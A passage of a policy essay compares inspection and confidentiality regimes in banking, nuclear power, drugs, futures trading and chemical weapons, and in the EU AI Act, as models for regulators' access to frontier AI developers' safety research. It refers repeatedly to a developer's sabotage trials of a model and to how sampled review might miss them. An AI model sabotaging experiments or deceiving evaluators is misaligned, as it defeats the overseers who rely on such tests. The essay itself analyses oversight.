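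Secrecy did more harm by protecting the supervisors from scrutiny. After the 2008 financial crisis, two reviews for the Federal Reserve and its New York branch found that supervisors recognized problems without insisting on swift correction, and that consensus slowed them down. Both reviews circulated mostly inside the system, and the Federal Reserve acknowledged that they were never formally completed. In 2022 the Board's staff rated the San Francisco branch's supervision of large banks "Strong" and praised the team responsible for SVB. Outsiders could not question these assessments until the bank had failed.

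The Federal Reserve Board then released letters and examination reports that it would normally keep confidential, because it judged that the public interest outweighed secrecy. An AI regulator should have the same power, but should ideally use it before a disaster.

That release did not end the dispute over why supervision failed. The 2023 review partly blamed looser rules and a less assertive approach under Randal Quarles, the official in charge of supervision until October 2021. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, the blogger bankregblog found these conclusions the most interesting in the review but also the vaguest. In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, by then in Quarles's former post, announced the initial findings of a new review by a consulting firm, Starling, which cleared Quarles and the looser rules. It found that supervisors knew or should have known of the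 main weaknesses by March 2022, and it attributed the delay partly to a "culture of risk aversion", according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026).

Both reviews have independence problems. Federal Reserve staff wrote the first, though not the staff who had supervised SVB. A letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in June objected that Starling had close ties to Quarles and that Bowman had voted for Quarles's deregulation. The Federal Reserve had not released Starling's full report when Bowman described it, so readers could not check which explanation the evidence supported.

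### A charter for AI companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, has proposed bank-style charters for AI companies. Banks cannot operate without a charter, and they accept examination in return. Unlike current AI laws, a charter would give the government a real benefit to exchange for developers' information, as in *Monsanto*, and would help show that developers had entered a closely supervised trade.

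SVB had a charter, but a charter gives supervisors power without making them use it. A charter may also be hard to revoke. When a bank fails, the FDIC can usually move its insured deposits to another bank over a weekend. If hospitals and power companies depended on one developer's model, no agency could move them to a rival's model that quickly, so a regulator might hesitate to close the developer. Congress would need to plan for continuity of service before relying on the threat of revocation.

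### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long kept at least two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power site. They work there every week, and the NRC moves them after some years to keep them from growing too close to the plant's staff. NRC rules require the plant to give inspectors rent-free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to security and radiation precautions. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. This access resembles what Altman promised evaluators, except that the plant cannot withdraw it.

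An inspectors' office inside a nuclear plant raises less of a takings problem under *Cedar Point* than an inspectors' desk at an AI laboratory would, because the plant holds a license. The NRC publishes most inspection reports and grades each significant problem by color, from green to red. It withholds company secrets and most security details, so a neighbor can learn that a pump failed but not where the guards stand. This division works because most nuclear safety findings reveal little that a competitor could sell.

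The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had resident inspectors when acid from the cooling water corroded a cavity through about six inches of steel in the lid of its reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining was holding back the pressure when workers found the damage in March 2002. Photographs from an outage two years earlier had shown rust-colored deposits on the lid. In late 2001 the NRC's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced that decision, a conclusion the NRC's chairman disputed. The owner later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution and admitted that its employees had misled the NRC.

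So constant access did not guarantee that inspectors would recognize a warning, or that their superiors would act on it if doing so would hurt the company. An inspector stationed at a frontier AI developer would face both problems, and the warning might be a few lines in a transcript thousands of pages long.

### The industry's private reviews

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, visit each site roughly every two years, spend about two weeks watching people work, and give the plant a grade. INPO does not publish the results. It presents them to the company's chief executive and compares the grades at private meetings of the industry's leaders. A poor grade is embarrassing and can raise the premium the plant pays to the industry's mutual insurer.

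The institute has a strong incentive to be strict because an accident at one plant could close them all. But it can't shut a plant itself, and its private criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania became effective only after the government intervened. INPO criticized the plant for years without getting its owner to make sufficient changes. In March 1987 the NRC received a report that operators were sleeping in the control room, and it ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the owner that its management was at fault, and the chief executive soon left.

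A similar body for AI would also have to deal with competition among its members. Most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so a plant in Georgia lost nothing by teaching one in Ohio how to maintain a valve. Frontier developers sell to the same customers, and an engineer borrowed from a rival might quickly recognize a secret training method. The body could employ its own reviewers, as INPO partly does, but it would lose the expertise of people who currently run such systems. Developers might still share incident reports, since most of them would suffer if one company's model caused a disaster.

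### *Critical Mass* and volunteered reports

INPO also wrote reports on unusual events at plants, based partly on candid accounts from staff, and gave them to the NRC on the understanding that the agency would not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group connected with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, requested the reports under FOIA, which led to eight years of litigation.

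In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the full D.C. Circuit ruled seven to four for the agency. For records that companies had to supply, it kept the older test of substantial competitive harm or damage to the government's ability to get information. It created an easier test for volunteered records, which were confidential if the company "would customarily not" release them to the public. The majority thought companies would stop volunteering information if agencies published it.

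The group replied that the NRC could order plants to hand over the reports and was accepting voluntary submissions instead to keep them secret. The court answered that FOIA does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. It also saw no evidence of collusion. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented because she wanted courts to keep an independent check on whether release would do harm. The majority's test relied largely on the company's own disclosure practices.

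*Argus Leader* largely ended the distinction between voluntary and compelled submissions, because the Supreme Court applied its privacy test to figures that the stores had not volunteered. A developer forced to file its sabotage test therefore gets much the same treatment under Exemption 4 as INPO did. Courts still use *Critical Mass* to decide what counts as "customarily" private. Whether a submission was voluntary may also affect an agency's ability to show the foreseeable harm that FOIA now requires for withholding.

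The case also held that officials who could subpoena a file are free to accept it under a promise of secrecy instead, and this holding may matter more for the voluntary model reviews under Executive Order 14409. If officials do this routinely, the public will depend on them to judge when a danger is serious enough to justify a subpoena.

### Drug factories

Under 21 U.S.C. 374, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors may enter a drug factory at reasonable times after showing credentials and a written notice. If the company makes medicines for people, they may examine records, files, processes and controls that bear on whether the drugs are adulterated or mislabeled. Courts have generally treated the industry as closely regulated, so inspectors rarely need a warrant. Refusing an inspection is an offense. Since 2012, the law has also treated drugs from a factory that delays, denies or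 limits an inspection as adulterated, so the company cannot lawfully sell them, which is usually a stronger threat than a fine.

The statute bars these inspectors from demanding financial data, prices, most sales and personnel data, or research data. But the research exclusion has a large exception for data on new drugs that companies must report or open to inspection under FDA rules. Inspectors can therefore see patient results from a trial of a new drug, but generally not a chemist's notes on a compound that the company abandoned before any trial. Congress could draw a similar line for AI by protecting failed training methods that never went into a working model and opening to inspection every safety test on a model that the developer uses or sells. Internal use should count because an AI model can do damage inside the company before anyone buys it.

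Under 21 U.S.C. 331(j), no one may use what inspectors learn about a secret manufacturing process for their own advantage or reveal it outside the department, except to a court in a case under the same act. Congress can still get the information. Unlike the Trade Secrets Act, the ban is not limited to federal employees, and the basic penalty, up to a year in prison, does not require proof that the person knew the disclosure was illegal. An AI statute with these terms would also cover a contractor who carelessly describes a secret test at a conference.

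The public sees a fair amount of what inspectors find, though often late. The FDA posts warning letters and some of the lists of problems that inspectors leave at the end of a visit. It redacts trade secrets and sometimes the name of the drug, so a patient may learn that a factory had a mold problem but not whether it made her tablets.

Inspection failed badly at Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs. FDA inspectors could read the company's official records, but the records were false. Members of Ranbaxy's board learned from an internal presentation in 2004 that the company had fabricated test data for many products. The FDA found out the following year from a former employee, Dinesh Thakur, not from its own inspections. In 2008 the Justice Department had to ask a court to make Ranbaxy hand over an outside consultant's audits, which the company said were privileged. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty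 in 2013 and paid $500 million.

### Should a regulator read the internal audits?

The FDA has a policy of not reading or copying a company's internal quality audits during routine inspections. The agency thinks companies would write less candid audits if inspectors might use them as a list of violations. It may instead ask a manager to certify that the audits took place and that the company corrected the problems they found. The policy has exceptions for litigation, court warrants and some investigations into suspected problems. It also does not protect the investigations that FDA rules require after a bad batch.

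A frontier developer could make the same argument about its internal safety research. An engineer who knows a regulator will read the research may be less willing to write that a monitoring system is useless. The developer could also skip a voluntary test, whereas a drug maker that skips a required one breaks the law.

But a quality audit mostly comments on records that the inspector can read anyway. If the FDA doesn't read the audit, it still has the batch records, the laboratory results and samples of the drug. In AI, internal safety research is often the underlying record. If a regulator agreed not to read the transcripts of the 400 sabotage trials, it would have no other evidence of what the model did in them. Those transcripts are closer to clinical trial results, which drug companies have to report, and the FDA's reasoning doesn't support withholding them.

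The exemption better fits a narrower class of document, such as a memo in which the safety team criticizes its own methods or management. Even there, other regulators have found less need for it. Bank examiners use banks' internal audits in their continuous monitoring, and in May 2022 they issued a formal finding that SVB's internal audit was not effective, which they could not have judged from a manager's certificate. The FDA itself dropped an equivalent exemption for medical device makers in February 2026, when it adopted an international quality standard under which other auditors already read such reports. If device makers' audits become noticeably less candid, developers will have better evidence for the exemption than they have now.

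A better way to protect candor, modeled on banking, is to let the supervisor read the memo but forbid it to publish the memo or pass it to private litigants. An AI statute could also bar officials from fining a developer for a problem that it found, recorded and promptly corrected. This immunity should not cover fabricated results or a danger that managers knew about and ignored, because the fraud at Ranbaxy continued despite the candid presentation.

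## Chemical plants and trading code, where secrecy changed the inspection rules

Banks and drug manufacturers let inspectors see most of their records and mainly dispute what happens to those records afterwards, whereas trading firms and chemical companies disputed the inspections themselves. The trading firms defeated a federal rule that would have given officials easy access to their source code. The chemical industry accepted international inspections, but with tight limits on what inspectors may see and take away, and companies have a right to compensation from the US government if an inspector leaks a secret.

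### Source code as an ordinary business record

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American futures markets, where computers place most orders. A faulty program can do great damage before anyone stops it. In 2012 a coding error cost the securities firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), proposed that November and known as Regulation AT, would have required firms that used automated trading to test and monitor their software. They would also have had to keep a "source code repository" with every version of the code in use and a record of who changed it, when and why. Firms would have kept the repository under Regulation 1.31, the commission's general rule on books and records, so officials could have inspected it without a subpoena.

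Giancarlo (2015), in *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, objected that this opened the code to the CFTC or the Justice Department at any time and for any reason. He argued that source code, unlike ordinary records of past trades, shows what a firm will buy and sell when certain events occur. At the commission's meeting, he asked whether code should be subject to a higher standard, such as a subpoena. According to a summary by FindKnowDo (2015), the head of the CFTC's market oversight division answered that the agency had investigative rights under Regulation 1.31.

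Giancarlo's distinction is a good one and also applies to AI. A developer's incident log mostly records past events, whereas a rival could immediately use the developer's training code. But code may also be the best evidence of why a program went wrong. Better Markets, a group that favors stricter financial regulation, told the CFTC that officials could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone.

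### A vote of the commission instead of a subpoena

The first proposal drew 54 comment letters. Many firms wanted the CFTC to use subpoenas, and some argued that the Constitution required it. Others feared that hackers would steal code from government servers. At a 2016 House hearing, all four witnesses raised concerns about due process and confidentiality, according to FindKnowDo's *House Ag Committee Hearing* (2016). Two of them added that officials would learn little from source code, because a trade also depends on many other things happening at the time.

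The code can be both priceless and uninformative. A rival could profit from running it, but an official who wants to know why it failed on a particular afternoon also needs the market data and settings it was using.

The CFTC revised its proposal in November 2016. In *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), it denied that it had ever wanted routine access to source code or a central store of it. The new version removed source code from Regulation 1.31 and gave officials two ways to obtain it. They could use a subpoena, typically in an enforcement investigation. For market oversight, such as finding the cause of a disruption, they could use a "special call", a demand that the commissioners would have to approve.

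The revision also addressed the complaint that code means little by itself. Firms would have to keep their log files, which record what their systems did, for five years, along with the code and its change history. They would not have to create any records they didn't already produce. The CFTC estimated that the revised rule would cover about 120 firms.

On security, the CFTC pointed to existing laws against disclosure, including the Trade Secrets Act. It said staff could inspect code at the firm's offices, read it on computers with no network connection, or move it to secure government systems.

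WatersTechnology's *CFTC Pushes Forward with Reg AT, Source Code Provision as Giancarlo Dissents* reported that the vote was two to one. In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Supplemental Notice*, Giancarlo (2016) argued that the special call's only purpose was to avoid the subpoena process. A special call would be no faster, since both required a vote by the commissioners, but the code's owner could contest the scope and timing of a subpoena and not those of a special call. He also noted that nothing would stop oversight staff from passing the code to enforcement staff, who would otherwise have needed a subpoena.

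He also objected to the security measures because the rule allowed them but did not require them. He wanted a promise that officials would read code only on the owner's premises or on offline computers, and would return it afterwards. He could cite several recent security failures. Hackers had taken 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency, and a retiring bank regulator had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives that he later could not find. The CFTC's own servers crashed in an attack hours after it announced that it would proceed with the revision.

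The commission's main reply was that overseeing a market and investigating a suspected violation are different tasks that need separate procedures. The tasks do differ, but that does not justify the special call, since an agency can subpoena records without suspecting anyone. In remarks the CFTC published, Giancarlo also rejected the idea that a market crisis leaves no time for a subpoena.

No court ruled on the constitutional objection. After *Patel*, the hotel case, a firm facing a penalty for refusal would normally be entitled to a neutral decision-maker, and commissioners who want to see the code are not neutral. The CFTC could have answered that futures trading is closely regulated, but that argument would have been weaker for firms that the rule would have required to register for the first time.

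Another difficulty was that many firms rent their trading software. The revision made a trading firm responsible for producing its supplier's code, although one large supplier, Trading Technologies, said it did not show that code to customers. A frontier developer that uses a licensed set of test questions could be in the same position. An AI statute should direct the demand to whoever holds the file.

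### Withdrawal in 2020

The CFTC withdrew both proposals in June 2020 by three votes to two. In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), it said it would not pursue rules that forced firms to reveal source code without a subpoena. That is a statement of policy, which a later commission could change. Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who voted for withdrawal, called the earlier plan a "likely unconstitutional" overreach.

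Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on Proposed Rules for Electronic Trading*, conceded that parts of Regulation AT "may have been a bridge too far" but thought the rest worth keeping. Commissioner Rostin Behnam objected to discarding a whole framework over a few parts the industry disliked.

The duty to preserve code was also lost, though it had been much less controversial than access to the code. The Managed Funds Association, a hedge-fund group, supported keeping source code and a record of changes so the CFTC could get them when it had good reason to ask. A legislature writing AI rules could pass the preservation duty first if it expects a long fight over access.

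In December 2020, the CFTC adopted three short principles in place of Regulation AT. They require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, supported the final rule and noted that the direct duties fall on the exchanges.

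An exchange can limit how many messages a firm sends, or disconnect it, without reading its code. When the volume of data from trading in Eurodollar futures rose about tenfold in autumn 2019, the exchange increased its penalties and began disconnecting repeat offenders. CFTC Commissioner Rostin Behnam thought that controls the CFTC set in advance could well have prevented the episode. He complained that the new principles required exchanges to do only what they already did, and he voted against the final version too (Behnam, 2020, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles*).

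This solution would be hard to apply to internal AI research. Every futures order passes through an exchange, but an AI agent working inside a laboratory may never leave the developer's servers. A company that rents computing power to the developer could cut off access, but it usually could not tell a sabotaged experiment from an ordinary one.

### A subpoena bill for securities firms

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stockbrokers and investment advisers, can examine their records without a subpoena. In 2017 Representative Sean Duffy, a Wisconsin Republican, introduced the Protection of Source Code Act (H.R. 3948). It would have required the SEC to issue a subpoena before compelling anyone to hand over trading source code or similar intellectual property. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill, but it never became law.

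The bill would have made it harder for the SEC to examine code routinely, though the agency could still have subpoenaed it. SEC staff generally need a formal order of investigation to issue a subpoena, and they are unlikely to seek one when nothing seems wrong.

The case of the investment firm AXA Rosenberg shows what such a rule might miss. In 2009 an employee found an error in the code of the firm's investment model, and a senior manager had others keep it quiet. The firm told SEC examiners in March 2010, after learning that they were about to visit. The SEC put clients' losses at about $217 million. The firm seems to have disclosed the error because a routine examination was coming, though no official had reason to suspect a problem.

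### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned chemical weapons since 1997. Under the convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit ordinary factories because many ingredients of weapons also have lawful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks but can also be made into mustard gas.

Governments declare the plants that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities, and the OPCW inspects some of them. It carried out 241 such inspections a year in the late 2010s. A plant that handles the more dangerous commercial chemicals gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which can last up to four days. Inspectors check that the quantities match the declaration and that the plant is not making anything banned. They seldom need to learn the real secret, which is often how the company gets a better yield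 than its competitors.

The treaty protects companies partly through a **facility agreement**, a contract between the OPCW and the government about one plant. The agreement settles in advance which areas and records inspectors will see, how they will take samples and where sensitive papers will be kept. American law lets the plant's owner take part in preparing it.

A confidentiality annex limits inspectors to the information they need and binds them to secrecy for five years after they leave the OPCW. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one plant may stay locked up at that plant. The inspectors' instruments can also run in a "blinded" mode, in which software compares a sample with a list of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches, so the rest of the company's recipe stays hidden.

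The treaty also lets any member state request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The OPCW's executive council can stop a frivolous or abusive request within 12 hours, but only by a three-quarters majority. The inspected state cannot refuse the inspection, but it can use **managed access**: removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, restricting what a sample is tested for, or limiting inspectors to a set number of rooms that they pick at random. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way.

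### What the negotiations and trials showed

The United States' 1984 draft treaty would have let inspectors into suspect government-controlled sites within 24 hours of a request. By 1991 the United States and several allies had retreated from that demand, largely to protect their own military and commercial secrets. Under the final text, a challenge team may have to wait up to 108 hours after reaching the country before it can enter the site. While it waits, it can monitor the exits for anyone removing evidence.

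No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so most of the evidence on managed access comes from rehearsals. Britain practiced on some of its own secret military sites in the late 1980s and found that hosts could usually protect their important secrets while still showing inspectors something useful. Choosing rooms at random helped because hosts could keep some rooms closed but could not pick which ones.

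An American trial was less reassuring. During the debate over ratification, Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told senators that soil and water samples taken outside a rocket-propellant plant had revealed the propellant's formula and how the plant made it. In 1997 the Senate approved the treaty on condition that no sample would leave the United States for analysis. This condition protects companies but stops the OPCW from checking a disputed result at a laboratory abroad.

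There seems to be no reliable count of trade secrets lost through OPCW inspections. The absence of well-known cases is encouraging, although a company may never learn how a rival got its secrets. The OPCW has had other security problems. In 2018 Dutch officials caught Russian intelligence officers trying to break into its wireless network from a nearby car park. In 2020 an investigation for the OPCW found that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality over a chemical attack in Syria.

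### Warrants and compensation under the 1998 act

Congress implemented the treaty through the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Officials first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, it must get a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

That second requirement could be awkward because another country's accusation might rest on intelligence that it will not share with an American judge. The treaty lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches, so the United States might lawfully offer less than full access, but it would still have to answer the accusation. The act also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The treaty has no such exception, and other countries could cite the American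 one to justify their own refusals.

The act gives companies an unusually generous remedy for leaks. A company can sue the United States for compensation if an OPCW inspector takes its property, and the law treats the inspector's conduct as an act of the United States for a public purpose. The company can therefore sue even if the leak was unauthorized, which would usually defeat a takings claim. It must make an initial case that inspectors took or revealed its information without authorization, and the government must then disprove it. The company must give a year's notice before suing.

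A company can also sue the United States for torts by the inspectors, and the government cannot claim immunity. The OPCW is not liable for its staff's breaches, so American taxpayers in effect cover the damages. The act requires the government to try to recover the money, and provides for sanctions on foreign companies that knowingly help to obtain secrets.

### The two systems compared

| | Regulation AT, 2015 | Regulation AT, 2016 | Chemical inspections in the United States |
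|---|---|---|---|
| Who may demand access | Officials of the CFTC or the Justice Department | The CFTC's commissioners, by vote | The OPCW for declared plants; any member state for a challenge inspection |
| Who reviews the demand | Nobody beforehand | The commissioners; also a court, if the owner contests a subpoena | A judge, if the owner refuses; the OPCW's council can stop a challenge |
| Where the material stays | With the firm until officials inspect it | At the firm, on offline computers or on CFTC systems, as the CFTC decides | Mostly at the plant; samples stay in the country |
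| Who pays for a leak | No special remedy | No special remedy | The United States |

Chemical companies were given judicial oversight and a promise of compensation, while trading firms were offered neither. This may help explain why the main American chemical trade association supported the treaty and the trading industry fought Regulation AT. But the two cases also differed in what inspectors needed, since a chemical inspector can usually do the job without learning the trade secret, whereas the CFTC was asking for the secret itself.

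### Model weights and experiment code

Model weights are more like the covered equipment in a chemical plant. A safety reviewer can usually run agreed tests while the weights stay on the developer's computers, and a digital fingerprint can confirm that the tested model is the one in use. Blinded analysis would suit hazards that experts can list beforehand, such as help with particular weapons, but like sealed computation, it would miss forms of deception that nobody anticipated.

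The 1998 compensation rule suits model weights less well. A single copy could be worth billions of dollars, and a rival that used stolen weights might disguise them with further training. If the government had to disprove every plausible claim, it might pay for thefts it had nothing to do with, unless it kept excellent access records. That risk would at least give the government a reason not to hold a copy. But the rule would compensate only the developer, not the victims if criminals used the stolen model in an attack.

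Hiding the sensitive parts of experiment code and transcripts often hides the evidence too. Regulation AT is a better guide here because it calls for preserving each version, recording who changed it, and keeping the logs that show what the code did. Giancarlo's conditions, reading on the owner's premises and returning anything taken away, would place little burden on a safety office.

Random selection could also leave most of the archive unread. In the sabotage test with 400 trials, a reviewer who read 40 transcripts chosen at random would have about a 72% chance of seeing at least one of the 12 failures, and one who read 100 would have about a 97% chance. These figures assume that the reviewer would recognize the sabotage and that the developer listed every trial. A sample this small would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

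Facility agreements would suit both kinds of material, and there are only about a dozen developers, so an agency could negotiate one with each. The agreements would need frequent revision, perhaps with every major model, because an AI laboratory changes much faster than a chemical plant. If inspectors had to wait as long to enter as they do under the treaty, developers would also have to preserve files from the day of notice, since a deleted transcript may leave less trace than a chemical in soil.

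## How European Union law settles the same conflicts

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained a general power to demand a frontier developer's safety research on 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. No American agency has such a power. The act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American companies. It calls these companies "providers" and gives them extra safety duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American laws.

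### Requests, evaluations and fines

The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must keep, plus anything else it needs to assess their compliance. The request must specify the information, as an American subpoena must, and it must also state a purpose and set a deadline. A provider of a systemic-risk model must test it and assess its dangers, so the Commission could ask for the results and transcripts of the 400 sabotage trials.

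The Commission can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Its AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API (a connection that lets software query it) or other technical means, "including source code".

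Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently withholds information or access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, adds procedural detail. The Commission's decision must name the components to be accessed and the technical means of access. The components may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the provider's own employees can access. Altman promised evaluators similar access at OpenAI, but under the regulation the provider can't withdraw it, and access is limited to what suits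 the evaluation's objectives.

The Commission may also make the provider switch off logs of what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This prevents the provider from learning which answers look suspicious, but it also removes a record that the provider might need to prove a leak.

The Commission normally chooses experts through an open call. It must consider whether a candidate has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify a candidate, but it would count against the assessors that OpenAI admitted in November, who are among the most experienced. A provider may submit a reasoned objection to an expert but has no veto.

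The rules also cover real-time data. The Commission must define how a provider shares such data and for how long, and may first invite the provider to suggest another method. This clause doesn't empower the Commission to demand a live feed of agent logs, so the Commission would still have to show that it needed one to assess compliance.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries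 of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed the requests to Euractiv but did not name the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The better reading is that the recipients had to answer, though this is not entirely clear. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding. Under Article 91 the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. The doubt arises because the requests were titled "Simple request for information", and elsewhere in the act a company may ignore a simple request. Article 91, however, doesn't distinguish simple requests from binding ones.

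Whether a demand for information is labelled a request or a decision could matter in court. In EU competition law, a company can challenge a formal decision ordering it to supply information, but generally not a simple request. If judges applied the same rule here, a provider that thought a request excessive might have to refuse and risk a fine before it could get a ruling. *Patel* protects American companies from having to take that risk. Even when a provider can sue, suing does not automatically suspend the decision, and the provider must persuade an EU judge to suspend it.

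### Entering a developer's offices

Articles 91 and 92 do not let officials enter a provider's premises. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which added an inspection power to the AI Act for AI systems but not for models as such. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot, and a model is the component that generates its answers. The new Article 75a mainly covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, along with AI built into very large online platforms.

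Officials may enter the company's business premises in the EU, copy data, question staff and seal rooms. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by decision risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of refusal.

An inspection of a frontier developer's AI system could also expose records about the model it runs on. For example, officials who visit the developer's Dublin office to inspect a coding assistant could come across the sabotage transcripts for the underlying model. Article 75a lets officials use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the act also contains the rules on models, so this limit may not stop them from using the transcripts to enforce those rules.

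Geography is a bigger obstacle, since American developers do most of their research outside the EU. An office in Europe may still let officials reach files elsewhere. The Commission demanded staff emails that two European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, said were on servers in China. In 2025 a judge of the Court of Justice refused to suspend that demand. The ruling was only interim, and the case concerned foreign subsidies.

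### How European courts limit inspections

Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* described the inspection powers in an earlier draft as comparable to those in competition law, so competition cases are the best guide to what courts will allow.

In January 1987, Commission officials looking for evidence of a plastics cartel went to the German chemical company Hoechst, which refused three times to admit them without a search warrant. A judge in Cologne at first declined to issue one because nobody had presented facts that justified suspicion. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the fundamental right to the inviolability of the home covered private dwellings but not business premises. It also held that officials may not interfere arbitrarily or disproportionately with anyone's private activities, including a company's.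 If a company resisted, the Commission had to use national authorities and follow national procedures. A national judge could check that force was not excessive but could not decide whether the inspection was necessary.

The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court and also covers many non-EU countries, gave companies more protection. In 1985, French officials investigating road builders searched 56 companies without a judge's authorization and seized several thousand documents. In *Colas Est v France* (2002), the court held that the right to respect for one's home can extend to a company's offices. It found that France had violated this right because the officials alone decided the number, length and scope of the searches. But the court accepted that governments may have more latitude with business premises than with homes.

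Six months later the Court of Justice adjusted its rule in *Roquette Frères* (2002), a case about a French starch manufacturer. The Commission now had to explain to the national judge what it suspected, why that suspicion was reasonable, how the company seemed to be involved and what evidence it was looking for. The judge could ask for more detail but could not demand the evidence behind the Commission's suspicion. Only the EU courts could decide whether the inspection was lawful.

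In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), Germany's state railway argued that the Commission should need a judge's approval for an inspection even when nobody resists. The Court disagreed because a company can get a full review afterwards. It still annulled two of the three inspection decisions because, before the first visit, the Commission had told its inspectors about a separate complaint unrelated to that visit's stated purpose, and they had found documents about it. The AI Office therefore could not safely use an inspection of a coding assistant as a pretext to search for evidence about the model. If officials found such evidence by accident, they could open a new inquiry.

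Article 75a writes most of this case law into the AI Act. The difference from the American rule in *Barlow's* is considerable:

| | United States, industries not closely regulated | EU, Article 75a |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before entry | A warrant, unless the company consents | A judge's authorization only where national law requires it |
| Grounds | Evidence of a violation, or a neutral inspection plan | The judge may ask why the AI Office suspects an infringement |
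| What the judge decides | Whether a statute and a valid plan or evidence support the inspection, and its scope | Whether the coercion is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary |

A European company gets less protection before the inspectors arrive and relies more on the courts afterwards. That works badly for a company with secrets, because an official who has learned a testing method still knows it after a court annuls the inspection decision. But the official must keep it confidential, and the Commission may be unable to use what it found.

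Routine visits could be easier to defend in the United States than in the European Union. An American agency can get a warrant to visit every developer in random order, whereas the European competition cases require reasonable grounds for suspicion. Article 75a does not expressly require suspicion before an inspection, and EU product-safety law has long allowed routine checks, so courts might relax the rule for AI.

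In EU competition cases, legal privilege covers only communications with independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area. Under *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), it excludes those with a company's own lawyers. The AI Office might therefore be able to obtain a memo on the failed sabotage test written by a developer's in-house counsel, or by its usual law firm in California, even though an American court would protect it. But under *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Commission can't compel a company to give answers that admit an infringement, whereas American corporations have no right against self-incrimination. The AI Act does not specify whether either rule applies to AI investigations.

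### Secrecy after disclosure

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it.

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also forbids EU officials to disclose professional secrets, even after they leave their jobs. The procedural rules put appointed experts under the same duties, which avoids the gap that Stauffer worried about with EPA's contractors. Article 339 sets no criminal penalty, but a victim can seek damages from the EU. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court ordered the Commission to compensate a whistleblower for half his losses after the drug company Roche identified him from documents the Commission had given it.

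The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, which member states had to write into national law, defines a trade secret much as American law does. It also makes disclosure lawful where EU or national law requires or allows it, so a provider can't refuse an Article 91 request just because the requested file is a trade secret. A separate exception in Article 5 of the directive protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Unlike the American exception, it isn't limited to disclosures to officials or lawyers, so it might protect someone who told a newspaper that a developer had falsified its tests.

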